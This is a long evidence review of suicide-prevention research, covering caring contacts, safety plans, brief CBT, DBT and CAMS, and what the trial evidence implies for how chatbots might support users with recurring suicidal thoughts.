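*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 randomised trials with 9,552 adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 trials with usable data on further attempts, the odds of another attempt were 28% lower with the intervention (pooled odds ratio 0.72, 0.54 to 0.95). In 15 trials, suicidal ideation was 0.20 standard deviations lower with the intervention (0.05 to 0.36). With a difference this small, the average person in the intervention group would score lower than about 58% of the control group, and the difference faded with time.

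The odds ratio for self-harm was 0.66, but with only four trials the interval ran from 0.22 to 1.97, so the interventions could greatly reduce the odds of self-harm or nearly double them. They also didn't clearly get more people into mental health care (odds ratio 2.25, interval 0.71 to 7.17, six trials). If letters and calls do prevent attempts, they may not do it by getting more people into treatment.

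The 0.72 includes trials of therapy, so it doesn't measure the effect of caring contacts alone. Of the 36 trials in the review, 17 tested short courses of therapy and only 11 tested letters, cards or calls alone. Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for those 11. Their estimates for therapy, 0.75 (0.49 to 1.14), and for therapy combined with contacts, 0.96 (0.28 to 3.32), are not statistically significant. These two groups supply 13 of the 23 trials behind the main result, so most of the other ten presumably tested remote contact, but the review gives no combined result for them.

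The pool is also missing some of the best evidence on caring contacts. Its 36 trials don't include those of Motto's letters, the postcards in Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran, or the military texts and emails. Several of these trials enrolled teenagers or people who had not attempted suicide, which would have made the trials ineligible. The WHO trial is among the 36, but it contributed only its data on deaths. The 0.72 excludes its result on attempts, 7.6% against 7.5% in more than 1,600 people, which would have moved the estimate closer to 1.

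Unpublished trials could also make the published average too favourable, since small trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many such trials are missing, adds imaginary ones to balance the published results and recalculates the average. Here it added four, and the odds ratio rose to 0.84, with an interval of 0.61 to 1.15 that includes no effect. Homan and colleagues put little weight on this because the method is unstable when trials differ as much as these do. A separate test showed no clear sign of missing trials, and leaving out any single trial kept the odds ratio between 0.68 and 0.78. Their caution is reasonable, but the trim-and-fill result and the missing WHO result together make a true effect somewhat weaker than 0.72 seem more likely than a stronger one.

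The trials are of middling quality. Homan and colleagues judged seven of the 36 to be at low risk of bias, had some concerns about 22, and judged seven to be at high risk. People know whether they are getting phone calls, and many of the trials relied on participants' own reports of suicide attempts. Dropping the high-risk trials hardly changed the results. The review's abstract rates the certainty of the finding on attempts as moderate, but its text rates certainty as low to very low for all outcomes.

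The review's table also overstates how many of the interventions were effective. Homan and colleagues list the Manchester pilot as effective, although repeat self-harm was nearly three times as common with the intervention. They also list the French one-month call as effective, but it was effective only among the people who were reached. If the Manchester mistake also affected the pooled figure for self-harm, it would matter little, because that figure is already too imprecise to use.

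Skopp, Smolenski and Bush (2023) published a meta-analysis of caring contacts alone, which is closer to our question, and Homan and colleagues count it among the reviews with promising results. The evidence on caring contacts alone looks much like the evidence on the broader group of interventions. *Preliminary Support for a Technology-Enhanced Suicide Prevention Intervention for College Students*, a September 2026 paper on a suicide prevention app, describes some evidence of fewer self-reported attempts within a year, and mixed evidence on suicide deaths and hospital visits. The evidence for caring contacts is therefore strongest for attempts in the first year. The evidence on deaths depends heavily on Motto's trial and the WHO's, both of which have problems.

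### How many people have to get a letter?

If 15% of people attempt suicide again under usual care, the odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.72 gives 0.127, a risk of 11.3%. The difference is 3.7 people in every hundred, so a service would need to reach about 27 people to prevent one of them from making another attempt. It would need to reach 16 at the favourable end of the interval, an odds ratio of 0.54, and 156 at the other end, 0.95.

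At the trim-and-fill estimate of 0.84, contacting 48 people would prevent one attempt. The interval ranges from one attempt prevented for every 19 people contacted to one extra attempt for every 53.

Brief contact might be worth paying for even if the pessimistic estimates are right. The Newcastle researchers estimated that their postcards cost less than 15 Australian dollars per person, and the control group spent 110 more days in hospital beds during the first year. But the number of people who must be contacted to prevent one attempt depends on how likely they were to attempt suicide without the contact. If only 2% of a group would attempt suicide in the period, the same odds ratio of 0.72 means preventing one attempt for every 181 people contacted. Nobody knows the rate among people who repeatedly tell a chatbot about self-harm, and it probably varies a lot among them.

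The timing of contact also matters. Inagaki and colleagues cite a study in which half of the patients who harmed themselves again did so within about 12 weeks. In their pooled analysis of two trials, further attempts by six months were about half as common with active follow-up (relative risk 0.48, interval 0.31 to 0.76). Nearly all the participants were in a Japanese trial in which case managers stayed in touch with patients and arranged their appointments, much more support than a postcard provides. By six months, 6.0% of the managed patients had attempted suicide again, compared with 11.9% of the others. By 18 months, the figures were 14.5% and 18.4%. Much of the benefit came early, and a first postcard sent after a month would have missed part of that period.

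### Who was contacted, and by whom

Most participants in these trials were adults recruited in hospital, usually after a suicide attempt. In Homan and colleagues' review, 31 of the 36 trials recruited from clinical settings, and the average age was about 36. A chatbot's users include teenagers and people who have never attempted suicide or seen a doctor about self-harm. The soldiers and marines in Comtois's trial are a closer match in one respect, since they qualified by having suicidal thoughts, but they were mostly young men in an institution that could follow them for a year.

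In these trials, the sender also started the contact. Motto's letters came unasked to people who might have heard from nobody else that week, whereas a chatbot user starts the conversation, possibly every night, and gets plenty of replies. If caring contacts work by reaching people who hear from few others, another message in a long conversation may not have the same effect. Participants received only four to thirty messages a year, so the trials provide no evidence about people who exchange that many in an evening.

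All of these letters and calls came from a person, or from a service where people had looked after the recipient. Whether software can send a caring contact is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on the system's memory. The Newcastle patients had all seen a psychiatric team and left with a plan for aftercare, and Carter and colleagues thought that the same postcards might have no effect if they came from a hospital that had treated people badly.

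## What do safety plans and brief therapies add?

A caring letter reminds someone that another person thinks of them. A safety plan adds a short written list of what to do when suicidal thoughts get stronger, made with the person while they are fairly calm. Brief therapies spend a few sessions on how a crisis builds and how to get through the next one. People who get a plan and then a series of phone calls seem to attempt suicide less often, though few studies have tested the plan without the calls. Some brief therapies cut attempts by more than half in a first trial, but one of them did not repeat that result when tested again.

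### The six steps of a safety plan

The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed the best-known safety plan. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, describe it as a prioritised list in the patient's own words. The patient works down the list until the crisis eases, but anyone in immediate danger goes straight to the emergency numbers.

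1. Warning signs are the thoughts, moods or situations that usually come before a crisis. They tell the person when to take out the plan, so "feeling bad" is too vague, while "I've stopped answering my sister" is usable.
2. Next come things the person can do alone, such as having a shower or playing music. Severe spells often pass within hours, and this step works when nobody else is awake.
3. The third step lists people and places that offer distraction. The person doesn't have to tell anyone how they feel, which suits someone who is ashamed.
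4. Then come people they can ask for help, and here they do say what is going on.
5. Professionals and crisis services come fifth, with their numbers.
6. The last step is to make the surroundings safer, by putting time and distance between the person and anything they might use to harm themselves.

The hotline number, which can be most of what a chatbot offers, is one line of step five.

The sixth step has its own evidence. In several countries, when a common means of suicide became harder to reach, deaths from it fell, and deaths by other means didn't rise enough to offset the fall. Countries can't be randomly assigned to such changes, so other factors may have contributed. But an effect of reduced access would fit Coppersmith and colleagues' finding that intent fades quickly, since a person who can't act during a short spell may no longer want to when it ends. Reducing access also helps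 people whom no risk score would have identified.

Doctors needn't be the ones to discuss safe storage with patients. In *Counseling on Access to Lethal Means-Emergency Department (CALM-ED)*, Mueller, Naganathan and Griffey (2020) had other hospital staff do so at the bedside and phone patients two or three days after they went home. They tested whether this was feasible, not whether it prevented deaths.

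### A plan made together

Imagine that a woman called Dana writes to a chatbot late one Sunday that the thoughts are back. One system might reply with reasonable suggestions that Dana has seen before: breathe slowly, go for a walk, call a friend, ring a crisis line.

Another system asks what was happening just before the thoughts got louder. Dana says she was lying in bed going over the week ahead. It asks whether anything has ever made a night like this feel shorter, and she says the radio did once. It suggests ringing a friend, but she says she can't ring anyone at that hour, so it asks who she could be with earlier on a Sunday without having to explain herself. She names her brother, who cooks that evening. Finally, it asks what might stop her from using the plan. She says she would never find it, so she makes it her phone's lock screen.

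The second list is shorter and would be useful only to Dana. She has also said what wouldn't work, which she couldn't do with the first. This may matter because people have to believe they can carry out a step before they try it. Young people in emergency departments who were less confident about using key parts of a plan were more likely to attempt suicide later, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. That is only a correlation, and the less confident may simply have been more unwell.

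Safety plans have largely replaced the "no-suicide contract", in which a patient promised a clinician not to attempt suicide. There is no evidence that such promises work, and *Safety Planning*, a review of planning at hospital discharge, warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts so as not to disappoint the clinician. A chatbot that asks a regular user to promise to stay safe until tomorrow could lead the user to hide suicidal thoughts for the same reason.

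### Plans followed by phone calls

The most influential study took place in American veterans' emergency departments. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared 1,640 patients, some at hospitals that offered a safety plan and follow-up calls and the rest at hospitals that gave usual care. Within six months, 3.0% of patients at the hospitals offering plans and calls had shown suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at the usual-care hospitals. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 paper on how to judge apps, puts the reduction at about 45%. Patients with a plan also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

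This study compared cohorts, although the paper on youth safety planning calls it a randomised trial. Nobody assigned patients or hospitals at random, so the hospitals that offered plans may have had better staffing or patients at lower risk.

Weinstock and colleagues have since run a randomised trial of much the same package. They recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide, or had suicidal thoughts with some intent, in the past month. Half were assigned to one planning session in jail, followed by calls from the same clinician for six months after release. Everyone got a year of monitoring, with emergency referral if needed. The trial counted attempts, preparatory acts and suicide-related hospital stays as suicide events. Among the 655 people released, those assigned to planning had 1.82 events per person per year, compared with 3.11 for the others (incidence rate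 ratio 0.58, interval 0.45 to 0.78).

Yet about the same share of each group had no events (45% with a plan and 47% without), and the first event happened about as soon in both groups. The clearest gap was among the people with the most events, with 12 people in the plan group having ten or more, compared with 27 in the other group. Capping the most extreme counts gave a similar result, so a handful of people probably don't account for the whole difference. The Newcastle postcard trial found the same pattern, but in the jail trial 89% of participants had attempted suicide before, typically four times.

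That makes the jail trial some of the best evidence for people whose crises recur, although 85% of participants also had a drug or alcohol problem and all had just left jail. The effect didn't depend on many calls, since only 27% of the plan group completed the intended four. The plan didn't clearly reduce suicidal thoughts. The plan group had 10.4 weeks of active suicidal thoughts in the year, compared with 12.9 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

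### When finding people at risk isn't enough

ED-SAFE, a study in eight American emergency departments, was designed to measure the effect of screening separately from the effect of the help that followed. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,376 suicidal patients followed in three phases. The departments first gave usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and finally added a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan and up to seven phone calls over a year. Patients could also name someone close to them, and the team would phone that person up to four times.

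| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening, plan and calls | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference. This wasn't quite a fair test, because the main benefit of screening is to find people whom staff would miss, and staff had already identified every participant as suicidal. The result does suggest that flagging someone already known to be at risk, as a company does when its classifier flags the same user every week, achieves little unless further action follows.

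If the intervention caused the whole difference, the third phase prevented one person from attempting suicide for about every 22 treated. The evidence is borderline. The raw difference in the share attempting suicide could be chance (relative risk 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but it was statistically significant after Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The phases also ran one after another, so something else that changed between them may explain the difference.

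The safety plan is even harder to credit, because patients filled it in themselves and only 37% of the 305 who completed a first phone call said they had received one. If the third phase worked, the calls probably accounted for much of the effect. Even patients who never picked up got voicemails and letters expressing concern, similar to the caring contacts in Motto's trial.

*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality*, a later feasibility trial, describes ED-SAFE as hard to sustain without research support. A second study, ED-SAFE 2, therefore worked on getting ordinary staff to make plans together with patients. Deaths by suicide and suicide-related hospital visits fell by 43% after adjustment. *Emergency department intervention reduces adult suicide risk*, a summary by the American mental health research agency NIMH, concludes that clinical staff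 could do the work consistently. However, wider screening may have brought in patients with milder problems, which would lower the rate even if the plans did nothing.

### What the pooled results mix together

A 2021 meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety plans and similar tools, with 3,536 adults in total. People who got a plan had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behaviour (interval 0.41 to 0.80). After a trim-and-fill correction for missing studies, the figure was 0.71 (0.59 to 0.86). The three studies that measured suicidal ideation showed no clear effect on it.

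Four of the six studies had a high risk of bias. The six included the veterans' study, ED-SAFE, the Kaohsiung postcards and a three-session therapy, so 0.57 does not measure the effect of a safety plan alone. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 narrative review, found that plans seemed to work better with follow-up calls or coordinated care than alone.

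The British psychiatrist Allan House thinks the meta-analysis was "too sanguine". In his letter *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (House, 2022), he objects that only one of the six studies made clear how it had handled self-harm that was ambiguous or that clinicians thought was non-suicidal. If the person classifying injuries knows which patients had a plan, they might count an ambiguous injury as an attempt in one group but not in the other. Nuij and colleagues answered in the *Authors’ reply* that the plans aim to prevent suicide attempts rather than non-suicidal self-harm, and that the objections didn't change their conclusions. That is a fair account of the plans' purpose, but it doesn't remove the possible bias. Because the plans target suicide attempts, the results also provide little evidence about users who injure themselves without wanting to die.

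Doupnik and colleagues (2020) reviewed a broader set of 14 studies, with 4,270 patients in hospitals and other urgent care. They pooled results for brief interventions, many of them a single encounter, and found an odds ratio of 0.69 for later suicide attempts, close to the 0.72 in Homan and colleagues' review. Patients who received an intervention had 3.04 times the odds of attending follow-up care. If 40% would have attended without one, that means about 67% did.

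The interventions again included calls, safety plans and short therapies. According to NIMH's *Brief Suicide Prevention Interventions in Acute Care Settings*, they also included care coordination, in which staff booked appointments and worked with families to remove obstacles. Staff who book an appointment do much more than a chatbot that suggests seeing a therapist, so it would be a mistake to expect the same threefold increase from the chatbot's suggestion.

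### Three sessions and six letters

The Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP) is a Swiss therapy for people who have recently attempted suicide. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. In the first session, the therapist films the patient telling the story of how they reached the point of attempting suicide. They watch the recording together a week later, and the patient takes home a handout to work on. In the third session, they agree on goals, warning signs and safety strategies and write them down. The therapist then sends the patient six letters over two years.

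The first trial, *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* (Gysin-Maillart, Schwab and colleagues, 2016), assigned 60 patients to ASSIP with usual treatment and 60 to usual treatment with a single clinical interview. Over two years, 8.3% of the ASSIP group attempted suicide again, compared with 26.7% of the other group. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* repeats the trial's best-known figure, an 80% lower risk. That figure comes from a model of how soon people attempted again, while the raw percentages give a 69% reduction. Either would be remarkable for three sessions, but only 21 people in the trial attempted suicide again, and only four therapists delivered the treatment.

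Later trials by Arvilommi and colleagues (2022) and Monn and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce the original effect of ASSIP. The first, in Finland, found no significant difference in repeat attempts between ASSIP and crisis counselling. Crisis counselling may itself help, so ASSIP might still be better than little or no care. But the original estimate was almost certainly too high, which makes it a poor basis for planning a service.

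### Brief cognitive behavioural therapy

Brief cognitive behavioural therapy treats suicidal behaviour as a problem in its own right instead of as a symptom of depression. It usually takes about 12 sessions. The patient makes a crisis plan early on, learns ways to calm down, and works on beliefs that contribute to the crisis, such as being a burden to everyone. Towards the end, they imagine a past crisis in detail and practise getting through it differently. Dialectical behaviour therapy, a longer treatment, also teaches skills for surviving a crisis.

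A 2025 trial tested the brief therapy with American military personnel and veterans who had suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour. STRENGTHENS, the group that ran the trial, reports that 5.6% of those who received the brief therapy attempted suicide, compared with 27.9% of those who received present-centred therapy. The group counts this as the fifth randomised trial to support the treatment. ASSIP is a reason to expect the real effect to be smaller, but five supportive trials are a much better record than ASSIP's.

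Present-centred therapy helps people with current problems but doesn't teach the suicide-specific skills. Patients in both groups had regular time with an attentive therapist and a reason to expect improvement. Any of these could explain the benefit when a trial compares therapy with a waiting list. They are much less likely to explain the difference in attempts in this trial, which probably came from what the brief therapy teaches.

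Suicidal ideation fell by about the same amount in both groups. This fits the jail trial and the pooled studies of safety plans, where behaviour improved more clearly than thoughts. Perhaps supportive conversation is enough to ease suicidal thoughts, but people need practice to act differently when the thoughts return. If so, a chatbot could leave its users feeling less suicidal without making an attempt less likely, and a company that measured only how people felt after a conversation would not detect this.

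How a therapist first asks about suicide may matter too. STRENGTHENS also describes a meta-analysis of 23 trials in which treatments that invited patients to tell the story of their suicidal crisis reduced attempts, while treatments that began with a checklist interview did not. The trials did not randomise the style of interview, and the two kinds of treatment probably differ in other ways. Still, asking for the story takes little effort, and chatbots that reply to a disclosure with screening questions may be copying the less useful approach.

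### What a chatbot could take on

A chatbot can help with much of a safety plan, which consists largely of questions and a written list. It could help a user find their warning signs, make vague ideas specific and ask what might get in the way. Someone who comes back after another bad night can say which steps they tried, and the chatbot can help them replace the ones that failed.

The sixth step, making the person's surroundings safer, is harder for a chatbot. It can raise the subject in general terms and suggest that someone the user trusts should help. It shouldn't discuss particular means in detail, because the same detail could help someone harm themselves. It also can't check whether anything has changed at home. A trained person is better able to have that conversation and to judge whether someone can stay safe tonight, since they can hear the user's voice and notice what the user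 avoids saying. People also have to book appointments and talk to relatives. In both the veterans' study and the jail trial, a clinician phoned the patient afterwards. It is unknown whether a message from software could replace that call.

A chatbot could teach some of the skills in brief cognitive behavioural therapy, such as ways to calm down. Asking someone to relive a suicidal crisis is riskier without a therapist, who can see when the exercise is going wrong and stop it. Trials of therapy delivered by therapists can't show whether chatbots work as treatment, so chatbots need their own trials.

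The research on digital safety plans from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests tools simpler than a conversation with a language model. Barrigon (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital safety plan to prevent suicidal crisis*, followed 78 emergency patients in Madrid for a year to see whether activating a plan in a phone app led to fewer return visits. *Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* (2025) examined much the same question without randomising patients. Patients who activate a plan may already be more willing to seek help, so fewer visits among them wouldn't prove that the plan worked. An earlier pilot, *Using a Tablet-Based App to Deliver Evidence-Based Practices for Suicidal Patients* (2021), did randomise patients, but it included only 31 and reassessed them after two hours.

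None of these studies shows whether a plan made with an AI is as good as one made with a clinician. Rein and colleagues' test gives some reason for doubt, since even models that recognised a crisis often left out a specific service or safety step. A trial could give everyone the same blank plan and follow-up calls, and randomise whether a chatbot or a trained person helps them fill it in. It would need thousands of participants to detect a difference in attempts, but a few hundred might be enough to show whether people still had the plan a month later and had used it.

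## What helps when the thoughts last for months or years?

A safety plan is for the nights when suicidal thoughts get stronger. Some people have these thoughts most nights for years, so a helper has to work out which nights are worse than usual. The best-studied treatment for these people, dialectical behaviour therapy, seems to make self-harm less frequent but often doesn't end it.

### A person's own baseline

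Trainee psychiatrists often learn to sum up a patient's suicide risk as low, moderate or high. Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, propose four judgements instead. Risk status compares the patient's risk with that of a particular group, such as other outpatients. Risk state compares it with the patient's own risk at another time. The other two judgements cover the people and services the patient could turn to now, and the foreseeable changes that could quickly raise the risk.

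In their worked case, a trainee rates his patient's risk as "low-moderate, I guess", and his supervisor asks how that helps with the future risk he is worried about. Together they reach a more useful assessment, which is that the patient is no worse than he has been for months, his wife and family doctor can help, and there is a plan in case the marriage breaks down or he starts thinking about suicide while drunk. Pisani and his co-authors think clinicians would agree more often on such comparisons than on labels, but acknowledge this still needs testing.

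Many clinicians call a person's long-standing level of risk chronic and a recent rise above it acute. According to *Suicidal and self-harm behaviors in emergency psychiatry*, a person with high chronic risk may not need to be in hospital if their acute risk is low and they have support, while someone with no history may need urgent help.

Suppose a man called Owen writes to a chatbot in his first week of using it, "I don't see the point of being here." The chatbot knows nothing about him, and the sentence could mean anything from tiredness to suicidal intent. The chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, whether he means to act on it and what happened today.

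By week thirty, Owen has written the sentence on about sixty nights, nearly always after a late shift, and has seen the emergency message each time. He usually adds that he would never do it to his daughter, and by the next afternoon he is asking about football. His risk is higher than most people's, but tonight it seems to be about where it has been for months. Repeating the message would be less useful than checking whether anything is different tonight, asking which steps of his safety plan he has tried, and talking about the shifts.

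On a Tuesday morning in week thirty-one, he writes the same sentence again. He lost his job on Friday, he has found someone to take his dog, and he doesn't mention his daughter. His risk is well above his own baseline, even though his words haven't changed, and he needs help from another person that day. If he had said in week twenty that his job was at risk, the chatbot could have planned for this with him then.

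Knowing a person's baseline can also make a helper complacent. *Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder* argues that alarm at each disclosure is often unjustified, because most patients with this diagnosis never kill themselves, even after years of suicidal thoughts. Yet *Treatment of patients with borderline personality disorder in the emergency room* reports that about a quarter of those who did die by suicide had been to an emergency department in the previous six weeks. A familiar complaint can therefore come shortly before a death, though the figure doesn't show how many similar visitors survived. A helper can also miss a slow decline. If Owen gets slightly worse every month, he will always look normal compared with last month, so the chatbot should also compare him with his best and worst periods.

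The Dutch guideline on suicidal behaviour, summarised in *Treatment policy for female adolescents in the grip of chronic suicidality*, sensibly advises clinicians to take chronic suicidal behaviour seriously every time, be cautious about responding with immediate safety measures, and consider more intensive care when there is also acute risk. Clinicians can do this without predicting whether someone will attempt suicide. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 paper, makes a comparison with chest pain, which doctors act on because of how serious it looks now, without first calculating the odds of a heart attack.

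### What self-harm does for the person

*Function and Psychotherapy of Chronic Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Hennings, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of why people injure themselves without wanting to die. Between 63% and 78% did so to manage painful emotions, and 33% to 56% did so to communicate distress or influence someone else. Some wanted to punish themselves or to feel something when they were numb, and others were trying to stop suicidal thoughts. One person can have several of these reasons.

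Relief helps explain why people repeat self-injury. Tension drops straight after the injury, which makes self-injury more likely the next time tension rises. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is that something unpleasant stops. But shame often follows. In a study that tracked patients' emotions through the day, self-injury predicted more bad feelings afterwards, which predicted more self-injury.

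Hennings thinks suicidal thoughts can work in the same way. In his example, a woman called Jess panics when her boyfriend questions their relationship. Thinking about suicide and reading about it online calm her, because they suggest a way out. Later she feels ashamed and more certain that she can't cope alone, so the next argument frightens her more. Some clinical observations support this theory, but it comes from work with one diagnosis. It would still explain how someone can have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them, and why telling them to stop thinking that way rarely helps.

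A helper who doesn't know what self-harm does for someone can easily give the wrong advice. A warm bath might help a person who is overwhelmed, but someone who is punishing themselves may feel they don't deserve one. A person who uses self-harm to keep suicidal thoughts away could be in more danger if they gave it up with nothing in its place. Therapists learn what self-harm does for a patient through a chain analysis, in which the two go through one episode step by step: what happened, what the patient felt and thought, what they did, and what changed straight afterwards and later. A chatbot could ask most of these questions, though it shouldn't ask for details of the injury.

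### Dialectical behaviour therapy

The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy, or DBT, for women with long-term suicidal behaviour. Most had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships and often a strong fear of abandonment. "Dialectical" refers to holding together two ideas that seem opposed, above all that patients should accept themselves as they are and that they need to change.

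Maxwell, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Dialectical Behavior Therapy in Reducing Self‐Directed Violence and Suicidality*, describe the standard treatment. It has four parts:

- A weekly group teaches the skills. Mindfulness is noticing what is happening without judging it, and distress tolerance is getting through a crisis without making it worse. Patients also learn emotion regulation, which means understanding and changing what they feel, and interpersonal effectiveness, such as asking for help or saying no.
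- In individual therapy, patient and therapist review a daily diary card. They discuss any self-harm or suicidal behaviour before anything else, then whatever is getting in the way of the therapy, then other problems.
- Between sessions, patients can phone the therapist for coaching. The call is usually short and helps them use a skill in the situation they are in.
- The therapists meet every week to support and advise each other.

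Linehan's 1993 manual also has a 24-hour rule. Therapists encourage patients to call before they harm themselves. After self-harm, patients get no extra calls for 24 hours unless the injury is life-threatening, though scheduled sessions go ahead. The rule is meant to teach patients that they can get their therapist's help by asking early, and that self-harm doesn't bring extra contact. At the next session, patient and therapist do a chain analysis of the episode.

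### What the DBT trials found

In Linehan's first trial, published in 1991, 44 women received either a year of DBT or usual care, and those who got DBT harmed themselves less often and less severely. To test whether any committed therapist would have done as well, Linehan compared DBT with treatment by therapists whom their colleagues had nominated as experts, in a 2006 trial with 101 women. The women in DBT were half as likely to attempt suicide.

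McMain and colleagues (2009) then ran a larger trial in Canada, comparing DBT in 180 patients with another structured treatment that combined case management, talking therapy and medication. Both groups improved a lot, with no clear difference between them. Part of DBT's success may therefore come from features it shares with other well-organised treatments.

A trial with 99 women compared full DBT with two partial versions. One combined the DBT skills group with a different kind of individual therapy, and the other combined DBT's individual therapy with a support group. Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups, but non-suicidal self-injury fell more in the two that learned the skills. Everyone in this trial also had a therapist, so it doesn't show that a chatbot need only teach the skills. In another large trial, people offered an online course in DBT skills harmed themselves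 more often than those who got usual care.

Quinlivan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 systematic reviews in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*. In the best pooled estimate they report, people who received DBT had five fewer episodes of self-harm than the comparison group by the end of treatment (interval 1.1 to 8.9), but the evidence on frequency was of very low certainty. DBT did not clearly reduce the share of people who harmed themselves again or died by suicide. In the 83 studies that Maxwell and colleagues reviewed, self-harm, suicidal thoughts and use of crisis services all fell during DBT, but only self-harm clearly fell more than in comparison groups.

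The results for cognitive behavioural therapy in Quinlivan's overview are almost the reverse. The therapy reduced the odds of any repeat self-harm within a year (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.66 to 0.99), but the overview concludes that it didn't reduce how often people harmed themselves. That conclusion looks too firm, because one of the main reviews in the overview found fewer episodes at six and 12 months.

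The results for teenagers are somewhat better. In three trials with 283 young people, about 12 fewer in every hundred harmed themselves if they received DBT (interval 2 to 22), according to *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*. The effect on suicide attempts was unclear.

Mehlum, Dibaj and colleagues (2026), in *Adult life outcomes for adolescents 12.4 years after dialectical behavior therapy*, traced 61 of the 77 teenagers in a Norwegian trial that compared 19 weeks of DBT with enhanced usual care. None of the 77 had died. Between about three and 12 years after the trial began, the DBT group averaged 25 episodes of self-harm each and the usual-care group 60, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap came mainly from the people who injured themselves most, and more of the DBT group had injured themselves at least once in that time (75% compared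 with 55%). By the final year, about 80% of each group had stopped.

The Newcastle postcards and the jail trial of safety planning showed the same pattern. A company that only tracked whether users mentioned self-harm again would miss this kind of improvement, because it would count someone who went from harming themselves every week to twice a year as a failure.

DBT's reputation is probably a little stronger than its evidence on suicide. *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (Arnold, 2025) summarises the guideline for American veterans and military personnel. According to the guideline, cognitive behavioural therapy was the only talking therapy with enough evidence for preventing suicide, and the evidence that DBT prevents later suicidal behaviour was inconsistent. DBT still has the better case for frequent self-harm.

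### Working on the reasons: CAMS

The American psychologist David Jobes developed the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality, or CAMS, as a framework for therapy. Clinician and patient sit side by side and fill in a form to rate the patient's pain, stress, agitation, hopelessness and self-hate. They write a plan for staying safe, then choose two problems that make the patient want to die, such as a failing relationship or self-hatred. CAMS calls these problems drivers, and the clinician can treat them with any suitable method. Every session starts with the same ratings and ends with an update to the plan. Treatment usually ends once the patient has managed their suicidal thoughts and behaviour for three sessions in a row.

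In a meta-analysis by Swift and colleagues of nine studies, five of them randomised, CAMS reduced suicidal ideation and hopelessness more than the comparison treatments, but had no clear effect on attempts or self-harm. A Danish trial compared CAMS with DBT in 108 people who had attempted suicide and had features of borderline personality disorder. It found no significant difference in self-harm or attempts, but was too small to show that the two treatments work equally well. In a small American trial, students who had made several attempts and had borderline features did better with ordinary counselling than with CAMS. The guideline that Arnold summarises neither recommends CAMS nor advises against it.

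So CAMS may be better at easing suicidal thoughts, and DBT at reducing self-harm. A chatbot could borrow CAMS's question about what drives the suicidal thoughts without claiming to provide the therapy. Over thirty weeks, Owen has talked about his wish to die many times, but perhaps nobody has asked him which two problems would have to change for that wish to fade.

### Questions, promises and going over it again

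Asking about suicide doesn't seem to put the idea in someone's head, though many people worry that it will. Gould and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,342 American high-school students and included questions about suicide for half of them. Two days later, the students who had been asked were no more distressed or suicidal than the others, even among those already at higher risk. Arnold also reports that screening doesn't seem to increase suicidal behaviour. This is good evidence for asking plainly, but weaker support for asking the same five questions every night, which could become a routine that the user learns to click through.

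The no-suicide contract, which safety plans have largely replaced, is much less useful than a plain question. In a survey of psychiatrists in Minnesota, Kroll (2000) found that 41% of those who used such contracts had a patient who attempted suicide or died by it after agreeing to one. A promise clearly shouldn't reassure anyone, though the finding doesn't show that contracts do harm, since these psychiatrists may have treated many high-risk patients. DBT therapists do ask patients to commit to staying alive and staying in treatment, but they then spend months teaching them how to do it.

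Rumination is going over distress and its causes repeatedly without getting closer to a solution, and two people can do it together. Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 schoolchildren for six months and found that girls who talked over their problems at length with a friend grew closer to the friend but also became more depressed and anxious. The children weren't randomised and the study wasn't about suicide, but it suggests that a conversation can feel supportive and still make someone worse. A chatbot can keep such a conversation going for longer than a friend can.

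The style of the conversation probably matters more than the subject. The psychologist Edward Watkins distinguishes abstract questions, such as "why am I always like this?", from concrete ones about what happened and what to do next. In his group's 2012 trial with 121 depressed adults, practice in concrete thinking reduced rumination more than relaxation training did, but there was no clear difference in depression. A chain analysis is concrete. But if Owen goes through the same late shift for the fortieth time and ends with nothing new to try, the analysis has probably turned into rumination.

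### Can attention make self-harm worse?

Clinicians disagree about how much contact to offer after self-harm. Some fear that extra attention rewards it. According to the theory behind dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), people whose ordinary distress is ignored learn that only extreme distress gets a response, so their distress escalates. If a therapist is brisk all week but very warm after an injury, the patient may learn the same lesson without intending to manipulate anyone.

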